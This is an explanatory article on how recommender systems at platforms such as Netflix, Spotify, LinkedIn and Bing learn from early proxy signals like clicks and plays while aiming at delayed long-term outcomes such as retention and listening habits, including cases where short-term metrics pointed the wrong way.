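# Learning from proxy metrics and delayed outcomes in recommender systems

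## Why recommenders learn from early signals

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items to show each person from a collection too large to look through. It might choose the posts at the top of a feed, the films on a television's home screen or the podcasts on the front page of a streaming app. Most large platforms use machine-learning models that predict how a user will respond to an item. These models learn from past responses, so their designers have to decide which response to predict. Clicks, likes and plays come in within minutes, but the results a platform usually cares about more, such as whether someone becomes a regular listener of a podcast or keeps a subscription, take weeks or months. These slow results are called *long-term outcomes*, and an early signal that stands in for one is called a *proxy*.

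### From impression to retraining

*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes LinkedIn's feed, which is a fairly typical recommender system. The system first retrieves candidate posts from several sources. A ranking model then estimates how likely the member is to take each of several actions on each post, including lingering on it beyond a set time, liking it, commenting on it and sharing it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results to score the post. It orders the posts by score, then adjusts the list using business rules.

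The weights reflect the designers' view of how much each signal counts, and changing them can change which post ranks first, even if the posts and the member stay the same. In a hypothetical example, post A has a 10% chance of holding the member's attention and a 2% chance of drawing a comment, while post B has 16% and 0.5%. If attention has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 5, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.185, so A ranks first. If a comment has a weight of 2 instead, A scores 0.14 and B scores 0.17, so B ranks first.

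Each appearance of an item on a user's screen is an *impression*. The system logs each impression with whatever the user did next, and the ranking model trains on the impression as an example and the action as its label. Most impressions lead to no action, and LinkedIn keeps only a random tenth of those without a click. It first trains its ranking model on three weeks of data, then updates it daily. According to *TAGR* (2026), Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, trains its live-stream advertising model continually on small batches of incoming logs and periodically sends the new parameters to the servers that answer requests.

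One reason recommenders learn from early signals is that tastes and catalogues change, so a model trained on old data falls behind. For GenRec, a ranker built on a large language model, Netflix trains a general model on its own data at long intervals, then trains it further for ranking much more often. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) reports that this second stage improved ranking accuracy on logged data by 35–50% when the general model was fresh and by about 80% two weeks later, partly because the general model had become outdated. The comparison covers predictions of what members will engage with next and doesn't measure the effect of waiting for a long-term outcome, but it suggests that two weeks is already a long time for a recommender to go without new data.

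Companies test a new version of a recommender with an *A/B test*, in which they assign users at random to the old or new version and compare what the two groups do. In LinkedIn's tests, the new ranking model raised time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%. Netflix gave GenRec about 10% of its traffic for four weeks, and its core metric rose by 0.006%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance without a very large number of members.

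### Learning by trying

The log holds responses only to the items that the system chose to show, so a recommender that only shows what has done well so far may never discover something better. Researchers study this as the *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several levers with unknown payouts and can learn about a lever only by pulling it. Each option is an *arm*, which for a recommender usually means an item. Pulling an arm to learn about it is *exploration*, and pulling the arm that looks best so far is *exploitation*. The reward lost by not choosing the best arm is the *regret*.

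Suppose a system has recommended one podcast 1,000 times, and 600 people played it. It has recommended a second podcast five times, and two people played it (numbers from *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017). A system that always picks the podcast with the better record will keep recommending the first indefinitely, even though five recommendations are too few to estimate the second podcast's play rate reliably. If that rate were actually 70%, the system would never find out, and it would lose an average of 0.1 plays each time it recommended the first podcast, a regret of 100 plays per 1,000 recommendations.

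The first step in the remedy is to express the uncertainty as probabilities. A *prior* is the set of probabilities that the system assigns to an item's possible success rates before it has data on that item. The simplest prior treats every rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. The system updates these probabilities as data arrive, and the result is called the *posterior*. The first podcast's posterior is concentrated around 60%, while the second's is spread widely around an average of about 43%. There is still about an 18% probability that the second podcast is better.

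Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, draws a success rate at random from each item's posterior and recommends the item with the highest draw. The second podcast therefore gets about 18% of the recommendations for now. One more failure would cut that share to about 10%, and one more success would raise it to about 29%. The method tries uncertain items that could still be the best, and it explores less as the best item becomes clear.

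Recommenders always have to learn from early signals because new items keep arriving. An item with little or no data is in its *cold start*, and a large platform has thousands of such items on any day. The image-sharing site Pinterest found that its models tended to favour older material. Past engagement predicts future engagement so well that a model learns to rely on it and underrates items without any. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a rich-get-richer effect that favours established content providers over new entrants.

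Textbook bandits also assume that the system sees the response to one recommendation before it makes the next. Real systems rarely do, even for clicks. Production systems often update their posteriors only every two to eight hours, according to *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the gaming platform Roblox. Until the first update, the algorithm has no data on a new item, and the item's prior alone determines how often users see it. The researchers simulated five items with success rates of 5% to 9%, added a poor one with a rate of 1%, and updated the posteriors after every 10,000 recommendations. The system collected about 8,030 successes with a simple prior that had a mean success rate of 50%, and about 8,800 with a prior fitted to the performance of the existing items.

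A rough calculation accounts for most of that gap. A random draw between 0 and 100% exceeds 9% about 91% of the time, so the poor item gets about 9,100 of the first 10,000 recommendations. Each of these has a chance of success 8 percentage points lower, for a total loss of about 730 successes. All of that loss occurs within one update interval, and a result that takes 60 days arrives 180 to 720 intervals late.

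### Speed against alignment

Delayed outcomes are useful mostly because early signals are ambiguous. Trattner (2026) points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that a person may finish a video because they enjoy it, because they are afraid or because they want to check whether it is true. Watch time alone isn't enough to reliably distinguish these reasons. Podcasts have a similar problem. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) reported in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* that the shows Spotify's users were most likely to try once were often not the ones they were most likely to keep listening to.

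Early signals can rank shows in a different order from long-term outcomes. Suppose that of every 100 people who see show X, ten press play and one becomes a regular listener, while of every 100 who see show Y, six press play and two become regular listeners. A system that learns from plays will favour X within the hour. A system that learns from regular listening will favour Y, which is the better choice if the goal is to build listening habits, but it will have no outcome data for weeks.

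McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) describe this in *Impatient Bandits* as a trade-off between how quickly a signal arrives and how well it matches the goal. The same trade-off appears well beyond podcasts. *SaFRO* (2026), on short-video search, contrasts clicks, which are abundant but superficial, with retention (whether users keep coming back), which is more telling but coarse, noisy and late. Li and colleagues at Netflix similarly say they train GenRec on proxies because the true long-term metrics are "noisy and delayed". The noise is a separate problem from the delay. One recommendation is a tiny part of what happens to a user over two months, and Maystre and colleagues compare isolating its effect to measuring what one unhealthy meal does to a person's lifetime health.

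For new items, the delay is the worse of the two problems. If the outcome is listening over 60 days, as in Spotify's podcast work, a show released last week has no complete outcomes yet. LinkedIn's three-week training window would contain no complete labels, and a four-week A/B test like Netflix's would end before any participant reached day 60.

More traffic does not make delayed outcomes arrive sooner. If a thousand people see a new show on 1 March and press play, their 60 days are up on 30 April, and the date would be the same for a million people. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025), a later and longer treatment under the same main title, models this by letting the number of days and the number of users per day vary separately. More users speed up exploration, but only more days bring in the late results. In one respect size makes things worse, because a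 larger service makes more recommendations before it has any complete outcomes to learn from. A service that makes a million recommendations a day will have made 60 million by the time its first outcome is complete, compared with 60,000 for a service that makes a thousand a day.

More traffic makes estimates of the behavior already observed more precise. If 20% of a show's first listeners come back the next day, a thousand listeners are enough to estimate that rate to within about 2.5 percentage points, and a million to within a tenth of a point. But having more listeners on the first day doesn't help determine how well next-day returns predict the other 58 days.

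Engineers and statisticians have developed three main responses. The first is to look for a better proxy, an early signal or combination of signals that tracks the long-term outcome more closely than a click does. Netflix does this when it gives more weight in training to the kinds of viewing that have tended to precede a member's return. Pinterest has tried signals from what users do shortly after an interaction. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) recommends these signals because they are denser and less delayed than retention. The second response keeps the true outcome as the target and corrects for the cases still missing. In a recent log, a customer who hasn't bought yet looks the same as one who never will, so a model trained on the log without correction will underrate whatever it showed most recently. The third response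 treats the early days as partial evidence and updates the posterior for the long-term outcome as each new day comes in. This relies on most slow outcomes becoming more predictable over time. For example, a listener who has come back on five of the first seven days is likely to keep coming back for the rest of the two months.

All three methods rely on historical data. They need earlier items that were tracked long enough to show how early results relate to results at day 60, or how long delayed purchases tend to take. They also assume that the new item is similar enough to the earlier ones for those patterns to apply, which can stop being true. The Pinterest work warns that a fixed proxy may stop tracking long-term value as users' interests change.

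### When the recommendation changes the user

So far, the only difficulty has been that the system must wait to observe the outcome. It recommends a show, the listener responds over the next two months, and the system can't see the full response until those months have passed. In the bandit model of Zhang and colleagues, likewise, each user receives one recommendation, the system observes the result piece by piece, and it applies what it has learned to other users who arrive later.

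Actual users come back, and what they saw last month affects what they do this month. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users of the social network X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. The study found that the algorithmic feed led people to follow conservative activist accounts, and that they kept following them after switching the algorithm off. The recommender had therefore changed which accounts even a chronological feed would draw from.

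A system that takes such effects into account has to evaluate whole sequences of recommendations to the same person. This is a *reinforcement learning* problem, and it is much harder than waiting for a late result. If a listener discovers a podcast through a search, sees it again on the home page a week later and is still listening two months on, it isn't obvious which recommendation to credit. Using a 60-day outcome solves part of the problem, since it includes the effects of whatever the recommender did next. But the measured value of a first recommendation then depends on the system that was running at the time. Introducing someone to a show may be worth much more if later home pages show it again than if they don't.

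## Choosing the long-term outcome

Anyone choosing a proxy first has to decide which long-term outcome it should stand in for. "Long-term satisfaction" is too vague to compute. A usable definition specifies what to count, how long to count it, and how much of the total to credit to a particular recommendation. A podcast service could measure how many minutes a person spends in the app over the next two months, how many days they return to the recommended show, or whether they are still paying at the end of that period. These definitions can favour different shows, and some need far more data than others.

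### Why retention is hard to train on

Retention seems a natural choice for a subscription business, since satisfied people tend to stay. Netflix has long used it as a metric. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) described A/B tests that focused on member retention and medium-term engagement. *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) called optimizing for retention alone "impractical", though retention remained the company's ultimate goal.

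These positions are compatible because judging a recommender takes much less information than training one. Suppose 2% of members cancel each month and a better recommender would lower this to 1.98%. An A/B test would need about 7.7 million members in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A very large company can run that test, but the test compares two entire recommenders, whereas a model in training has to learn which individual recommendations helped. If the improvement came in equal parts from 1,000 recommendations per member, each would have a thousandth of the effect. Halving an effect quadruples the sample needed to detect it, so detecting the effect of a single recommendation would take a million times as much data.

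A renewal also carries little information about any particular film. Most members don't consider cancelling in a given month, so they renew regardless of whether a particular suggestion was good. Those who do leave may have lost a job, objected to a price rise or finished the one series they joined to watch. When someone leaves after a month of dull suggestions, the system receives a single negative label at the end and can't tell which suggestions mattered.

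Even measures that respond more readily than cancellation change little when recommendations change. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of an experiment at Netflix, cites an estimate that returning to matrix factorization, the main recommendation method of ten years earlier, would reduce the number of days on which members play something by 4%. If a decade of better algorithms has only that much effect on active days, the effect of recommending one title on one evening must be very small.

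### Netflix's proxy rewards

Netflix therefore trains on a *proxy reward*, a score based on what a member does with a recommended title. In an example from Pan and colleagues, the score for recommending the series *One Piece* depends on whether the member plays it, finishes it and gives it a thumbs-up. The simplest proxy reward is 1 for a play and 0 otherwise. They consider this a strong baseline but warn that optimizing it too heavily promotes clickbait, titles that members play but then find disappointing.

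Netflix calls the search for a better reward function *reward engineering*. The team forms a hypothesis about which behaviour indicates satisfaction, changes the reward to reflect it, trains a new recommender on that reward and runs an A/B test. The recommender learns only from the reward, and the team uses longer-term results at the last step to decide whether the new reward is an improvement.

Pan and colleagues report that models with better inputs or architectures often do better on logged data but then produce flat or even negative results in A/B tests. They usually attribute this to a reward that doesn't fully match long-term satisfaction. A stronger model finds more titles that score well, including any that score well without satisfying users. To fix this, they adjust the reward and test again.

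Netflix has kept this approach in its newer work on the GenRec ranker. Li and colleagues train separate models on historical data to estimate how strongly each kind of engagement correlates with later outcomes, such as returning to the service or exploring more of the catalogue. They use these estimates to weight the training examples. If finishing a documentary had a weight of 2 and sampling a comedy a weight of 0.5, an error on the documentary would count four times as much. Other weights balance films against games and live events to meet business goals, so the ranker learns from company priorities as well as estimated satisfaction.

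Pinterest similarly substitutes follow-up signals for the long-term outcome. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* defines the ideal target as whether a user returns and stays active within a set period. It replaces that target with a points total based on these signals, in which merely opening an image or leaving earns no points.

These rewards don't measure how much credit a recommendation deserves. A member who finishes a hit series might have found it anyway, or might have enjoyed the next title on the list just as much. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much engagement Netflix would lose if it removed a title and the recommender substituted its next-best choice. Suppose 20% of the people who see a hit play it, and 19% would play its replacement. For a niche documentary, the figures are 8% and 3%,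 so the documentary adds five times as many plays each time it appears. But if the hit is a candidate for 90% of members and the documentary for 10%, the hit adds more plays overall, 0.9 per 100 members compared with 0.5.

Guo and colleagues checked their method against 11 A/B tests in which Netflix had removed rows of titles from the homepage. Their estimates accounted for about 82% of the variation in the measured losses. The method helps assign credit, but because it works with either a short-term or a long-term reward, it doesn't help choose the outcome.

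### Listening habits at Spotify

Spotify trained some of its podcast recommendations directly on a slow outcome. Maystre and colleagues made this possible by choosing an outcome much narrower than retention, the number of days in a 60-day window on which the user listens to the recommended show. They hypothesize that recommendations contribute to long-term satisfaction largely by helping people form habits with particular items, such as playing a news podcast every morning. Because they count days, a four-hour binge counts for less than ten minutes on each of two mornings. They chose 60 days because it is long enough for a podcast habit to show and short enough to measure in an experiment.

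They start from a general reinforcement learning problem, in which the value of showing someone a podcast today is the expected total reward from all that person's future use of the app, if the existing recommender makes every other choice. That total is as noisy as retention. To make the problem manageable, they assume that the total reward is a sum over shows, with one point for each day a person listens to a given show. They also assume that recommending a show affects future listening only to that show, which lets them ignore everything else the person does in the app. They acknowledge that this isn't strictly true. A new podcast may take time from an old one, lead the listener to similar shows or annoy them enough to close the app.

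A further assumption is that once someone has listened to a show, it no longer matters how they came to it. A person who tried it after seeing a banner should be as likely to return as someone with the same tastes and listening history who searched for it. Spotify can then learn how well a show keeps its listeners from everyone who has discovered it anywhere in the app. With these assumptions, the value of a recommendation becomes a product of two differences:

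Value = (chance of listening today with the recommendation − chance without it) × (expected listening days if the person listens today − expected days if they don't)

The subtractions matter most for familiar shows. If a daily listener has an 80% chance of playing a show with a recommendation and a 78% chance without one, the recommendation adds only 2 percentage points. For a lapsed listener, the chances might be 15% and 5%, a gain of 10 points. In historical data on three podcasts, Maystre and colleagues similarly found that recommendations often had the largest estimated effect on people who had been listening less. They had not yet tested this on users.

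For shows that the user has never tried, both subtracted terms are close to zero. In one experiment, Spotify selected new shows for a group of users but withheld the promotions, and those users were about a tenth as likely to discover the shows as users who saw them. The formula therefore reduces to a simpler score:

Score = chance of a first listen per impression × (1 + expected further active days)

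The 1 stands for the day of the first listen. Spotify already had a model that predicts the chance of a first listen, which the researchers call *clickiness*. They added a model for the number of further days, which they call *stickiness*. For each show, they took people who had discovered it more than 60 days earlier, counted the days on which each person came back, and fitted a regression that predicts this number from the person's tastes. A show released last week has no such listeners, a problem that Zhang and colleagues later addressed with a bandit.

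An invented example shows how the score changes a ranking. The active days here include the day of the first listen.

| Show | Chance of a first listen | Active days per listener | Active days per impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 2 | 0.24 |
| B | 9% | 4 | 0.36 |
| C | 6% | 8 | 0.48 |

A recommender trained on clicks would rank the shows A, B, C, but Spotify's score ranks them C, B, A. Show C brings half as many first listens as A but twice as many listening days.

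The reversal depends on the horizon. If the averages after one week were only 1.8, 2.2 and 2.6 days, the scores would be about 0.22, 0.20 and 0.16, in the same order as clicks, because most of C's advantage comes later. The reversal also depends on how much weight the later days get. Spotify tested a variant that uses the square root of stickiness, which shrinks the differences between shows. Taking the square root of the active days in the table would put B first at 0.18, with A and C tied at 0.17.

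Narrowing the outcome makes it much easier to measure. Maystre and colleagues compared ways of estimating the long-term value of two recommenders from an A/B test. They couldn't distinguish the two using total podcast listening over 60 days, even with 2.56 million observations. The standard error was more than 350 times that of the two-model approach, so they would have needed more than 120,000 times as much data to be equally precise. However, the two methods estimate the same quantity only if the two-model approach's assumptions hold.

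Better evidence comes from users' behavior in an A/B test of a banner near the top of Spotify's home screen in 12 markets. During the test week, each user saw one recommendation from a list of between 3 and 74 Spotify exclusives, depending on the market, and Spotify tracked their listening to that show for 60 days. The control group saw the show they were most likely to try. For 37% of users, every version of the recommender would have picked the same show, so the results cover the other 63%. Among them, recommending by the long-term score led to fewer first listens than the control but 32% more active days and 81% more minutes with the recommended show. Median minutes also rose by more than 80%, so a few devoted fans can't account for the result. The stickiness model had learned from discoveries across the whole app, and its predictions closely matched banner listeners' later behavior. This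 supports the assumption that long-term listening doesn't depend on how a user discovers a show.

The banner test measured only listening to the recommended show, and that listening could have displaced other podcasts. To measure the wider effect, a nine-week test reordered the "Shows you might like" row, for which tens of thousands of shows were eligible. In week eight, users who saw the long-term ranking spent 1.7% more time on podcasts overall than the control group. Their listening to newly discovered shows over the first six weeks was 6.2% higher, and the number of users with at least one lasting discovery was 5.4% higher. A lasting discovery was a new show that a user played on three or more days for at least two hours in total. The benefits took many weeks to appear in full, so a short test would have underestimated them.

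The extra listening therefore didn't simply replace other podcasts. It may still have replaced music or time away from the app, and the reported outcomes don't include whether people kept their subscriptions.

### Engagement and what users value

Spotify's score treats more listening days as better, but long-term engagement may itself be only a proxy for how much people value what they get. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. The paper's model divides a user into an impulsive self, which reacts to each item as it appears, and a reflective self, whose preferences are treated as the user's real ones. The reflective self decides whether to open the app,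 but after each item the impulsive self has a probability *p* of going straight on to the next, even if the reflective self would rather stop.

Suppose that the time each item takes is worth 1 to the user, and that a typical visit offers ten items worth 1.5 each, for a net benefit of 5. After that, the content is worth nothing, so each extra item reduces the net benefit by 1. The average number of extra items is *p*/(1 − *p*). If *p* is zero, the user views ten items and leaves. At 0.5, they view 11 items on average and the benefit falls to 4, and at 0.8 they view 14 and it falls to 1. Once *p* passes about 0.83, the expected benefit is negative and the user stops visiting. As *p* rose, a platform that measured only session length would see it climb from 10 items to 15 and then drop to zero.

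The platform could also have reached 14 items by offering four more that the user wanted, which would have raised the benefit to 7. Session length is the same in both cases, so the platform can't use it to tell whether the benefit is 7 or 1.

The model gives some support for using outcomes like Spotify's. Because the reflective self decides whether to come back, return visits are better evidence of value than long sessions. They are still weak evidence, since the user in the example keeps visiting whether the benefit is 5 or 1. The model also omits a feature of addiction, which is that past use changes how people feel when they continue and when they stop. This matters for Spotify because a count of active days can't show whether users want the habit.

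The obvious alternative is to ask people what they want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. It asked each person whether they wanted to see tweets like the first ten that Twitter's algorithm chose for them, and like the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, and Twitter's own experiments had found that it increased time on the platform. Users rated its choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent tweets, and they rated its political choices 0.18 lower. They also judged the algorithm's tweets 0.47 standard deviations angrier. The algorithm was predicting quick reactions such as replies and retweets, so a recommender trained on a 60-day outcome might not have the same problem.

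Stated preferences also have drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's survey answers, the resulting selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A real system might do better because a platform has far more than 20 tweets to choose from, perhaps including more civil ones from political opponents.

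The wording of the question matters too. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested three survey questions on video recommendations at Meta, with about 59,000 to 76,000 responses to each. The questions were whether the video was worth the person's time, how well it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. A model using 28 days of past behaviour predicted whether each person would come back the next day with 78% accuracy. Adding the answer about returning raised accuracy to 83%, while the other two answers made no significant difference.

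A single survey answer added information that weeks of behaviour lacked, but the question that worked asked people to forecast their own behaviour. Asking whether a video was worth their time comes closer to measuring what they value, and it didn't improve the prediction of next-day returns. A platform that cares whether people's time was well spent therefore can't assume that next-day returns will show this. The link might be stronger over months, which the study didn't cover.

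Behavioural measures are practical mainly because they cover every user. Few people answer surveys, and those who do may be unusual, whereas every user leaves a record of what they played. People may also say they want documentaries and never watch one. Bakhshi and colleagues addressed the shortage of survey answers by training a model to predict the response for any user and video from behavioural signals and information about the video. The platform then moved videos up or down the ranking according to the prediction. In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.03% and "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%. Even this survey-based ranking relies heavily on behaviour, which the survey answers help interpret.

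Surveys can also check a behavioural outcome without replacing it. A podcast service could ask a sample of listeners, 60 days after they discovered a show, whether they were glad to have found it. If the shows with the most active days also got the best answers, the service would have some reason to trust active days as its outcome. If they didn't, a better forecast of active days would make the recommender better at promoting the wrong shows.

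## How and how often short-term signals mislead

Platforms have to train recommenders on signals that arrive sooner than the long-term outcome they have chosen, and these signals can fail in two ways. A proxy may track the outcome only loosely, so that a recommender relying on it finds good items but misses the best ones. A platform can still use such a proxy while it looks for a better one. Alternatively, whatever raises the proxy may lower the outcome. Using this kind of proxy at all does harm, and the harm grows as the recommender gets better at raising the proxy.

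### A loose proxy and a harmful one

Suppose a recommender must choose one of 200 items whose long-term values follow a normal distribution. The best item is, on average, 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. But the recommender picks the item with the highest score on a proxy that has a correlation of 0.6 with long-term value. That score also averages 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, but the item's expected long-term value is only 0.6 × 2.75 = 1.65 standard deviations above the mean. The recommender loses 40% of the possible gain but still does much better than a random choice, which gains nothing on average. Choosing from more items increases the expected gain. With 10,000 items, the highest proxy score averages 3.85 and the expected gain rises to 2.31.

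Predicted clicks at Instagram seem to have been a loose proxy for how much a notification would change what the user did. Meta (2022) described replacing a model that predicted clicks with one that estimated that change. Instagram then sent substantially fewer notifications, with no decline in engagement. Presumably many of the earlier notifications had gone to people who would have opened the app anyway, so their clicks added little engagement.

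A proxy can also rise when users are worse off. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, described a bug in a test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and clicked on more ads when the ordinary results were so bad. Bing's executives were using its share of all searches and its revenue per search as long-term goals, so the bug counted as a large improvement by these measures.

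To find the problem, the Microsoft team split the number of queries per month into three factors:

Queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

An A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so total queries can change only through sessions per user and queries per session. More sessions per user suggest that people like the service enough to return, while more queries per session often mean that they are struggling to find what they want. If someone goes from 20 sessions of 2 queries to 18 sessions of 2.5, their total queries rise from 40 to 45 even though they return 10% less often. Kohavi and colleagues therefore made sessions per user a key part of the metric Bing used to judge its experiments.

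Statisticians call this kind of failure the *surrogate paradox*. People who score higher on the proxy tend to have better outcomes, yet an action that raises the proxy makes the outcome worse.

### Why correlation across users can't separate them

Users who score high on a proxy can stay longer even when the proxy is loose or harmful, so the correlation platforms often cite in a proxy's defense doesn't show that it is a good one. Suppose light users click twice a week and are active on 5 of the next 60 days, moderate users click six times and are active on 20, and heavy users click ten times and are active on 35. Clicks and active days are perfectly correlated across these groups, and each extra weekly click goes with 3.75 more active days.

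Now suppose the platform improves its search box, which gives everyone one more click a week and one more active day. Or suppose it promotes sensational headlines, which give everyone one more click but two fewer active days. After either change, the three groups still lie on a straight line with the same slope, so the correlation is still perfect. A model fitted to these users would predict 3.75 extra active days from each change, but the true effects are +1 and −2.

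The correlation in this example comes from differences between people that no recommendation caused. Someone with a lot of free time clicks more this week and also returns more next month. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* reports that Pinterest users came back sooner after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones, by a median of about 2.2 hours. The paper acknowledges that this finding is observational. The Bing bug shows why that matters, since poor search results can lengthen a session by making the task harder. The paper also reports that signals of shallow, high-volume browsing were often misleading once the analysis adjusted for how much each person had seen. Someone who scrolls past 500 images will tap on more of them than someone who sees 50, without necessarily liking any of them more.

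Adjusting for such differences works only if the platform has recorded the ones that matter. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) cites a 21-month experiment in which the radio service Pandora varied how many ads people heard. Researchers compared the experimental results with estimates from observational data, using several methods that included detailed controls. The observational estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Telling a loose proxy from a harmful one requires randomized experiments that measure both the proxy and the outcome.

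### Reversals on record

The most detailed public account of a reversal is *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013), which describes an experiment at Bing. The experiment ran for 47 days between January and March 2011 with 2.2 million users, and Bing deliberately gave about half of them results from an older, weaker ranking algorithm. On the first day, this group made 3.66 different queries per session, compared with 3.57 in the control group, and the figure stayed about 1% higher for the first two weeks.

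Sessions per user rose for the first three days and then declined, but the difference took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. Over the whole experiment, users with the worse results searched on an average of 4.500 days, compared with 4.515 in the control group, a drop of 0.335%. The time between their first and last active days was about the same, so they were using Bing a little less often rather than abandoning it.

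A team that counted queries for three days would have preferred the worse algorithm. Song and colleagues counted a query as successful if the user clicked on a result and stayed there for more than 30 seconds, and the success rate fell as soon as the results got worse. A team that used this rate instead would have identified the better algorithm in the same three days.

One change at YouTube looked like a mistake for several weeks because watch time fell, but watch time later rose. In 2015 the company noticed sensational, tabloid-style videos on people's home pages and began to demote them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 book in which YouTube's Goodrow said that watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months had recovered and was higher than in a group without the change. Goodrow's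 2021 post for YouTube also reports an increase, of 0.5% over two and a half months, but doesn't mention the initial drop.

In an earlier change, in 2012, YouTube began to rank videos partly by how long people watched them. Views immediately fell by 20%, according to the same post. A company judging the change by views would have cancelled it within days, but Cunningham and colleagues report that retention rose in the long term.

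Facebook had a similar experience in an experiment lasting more than a year, when it sent only the notifications it considered relevant. Time spent on the app fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. Sigerson and colleagues take this from a 2022 article by Meta's analytics team. Sending fewer notifications would reduce time spent at first because each one brings some people back that day. The later gain may have come from people paying more attention to the remaining notifications, or from fewer people turning them off.

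Facebook also kept a random group of users on a version of its ranking with fewer penalties for low-quality content. Removing the penalties for clickbait and for links to "ad farms", pages that exist mainly to show advertising, made the most difference. After one month, the group was more active than other users by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years it was less active. Cunningham and colleagues take the first result from a 2019 internal Facebook document and the second from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. They don't give the size of the later drop, so this case is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Facebook was also changing its main ranking during those two years, which may have affected the final comparison.

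These cases all involve the quality or relevance of what people saw, and *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) suggests why early signals would fail there. It argues that engagement measures a person's immediate reaction and therefore rewards content that looks good. This works well enough for jokes and pictures, which people can judge immediately, but readers click on a headline before finding out whether the story is true. Suppose all publishers choose their most clickable headlines, but honest publishers choose only from true ones. The most clickable headlines will then be false more often than average. Readers grow sceptical, but they still click on some of these headlines because an intriguing one occasionally turns out to be true.

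Reversals can also happen without anything like clickbait. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows mathematically that a new algorithm can retain more users in an A/B test even though it will retain fewer in the long run. Suppose half of a service's users are casual, with a 50% chance of staying from one month to the next, and half are loyal, with a 95% chance. A new algorithm raises the casual users' chance to 54% but lowers the loyal users' chance to 93%, which shortens a loyal user's expected stay from 20 months to about 14. After one month, the new algorithm has kept 73.5% of the users, compared with 72.5% for the old one. After three months, it has kept 48.1%, compared with 49.1% for the old one. By then, most of the casual users have left under either algorithm, while the losses among loyal users continue to compound.

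### How often the sign changes

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (August 2026) grew out of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them did not consider it a prevalent concern that an effect might change sign between the short and the long run. They expected this mainly in three settings: changes to signals of content quality or relevance, games that extract more money from players until they leave, and some pricing experiments, such as those at Airbnb, where the time between booking and stay can distort a short test.

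Microsoft had reached a similar view by 2012. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the company's researchers looked for an experiment in which an effect was statistically significant in one direction and later significant in the other, and couldn't find one. The degraded Bing results fit this finding, because the early rise in sessions per user never reached significance. Some apparent reversals are only noise. Kohavi and colleagues show a test in which the estimated effect started well below zero and rose steadily for four days. Extending that trend in a straight line would have put the effect above zero within the week. Early estimates use little data, so they often start far from the true effect and drift towards it, which the team might have mistaken for users warming to the feature.

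Netflix has published the most systematic comparison. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) analyzed 200 tests of personalization algorithms with 1,098 test arms (versions compared with a control). For each arm, they used the first 14 days of an outcome to predict its daily average over 63 days. They then checked whether the prediction would have led to the same launch decision as the full 63 days of data, if Netflix launched every arm with a significant positive effect. The decisions agreed about 95% of the time. Of the arms Netflix would have launched based on the prediction, 79% also had a significant positive effect over the full 63 days. Netflix would have launched 65% of all the arms that had such an effect.

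The agreement rate is high partly because most arms did not qualify for launch. The three percentages imply that only about 105 of the 1,098 arms passed at two months. Launch decisions based on the prediction would have included about 68 of these, missed 37 and included another 18 that didn't pass. A rule that never launched anything would have agreed with the two-month decisions about 90% of the time.

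More reassuringly, none of the mistaken launches had a significantly negative effect at two months. The usual error was missing a good change, which may be acceptable in exchange for speed. Zhang and colleagues at Netflix estimated that running about 53% more two-week tests would make up for the missed gains, and that shorter tests could allow up to 300% more.

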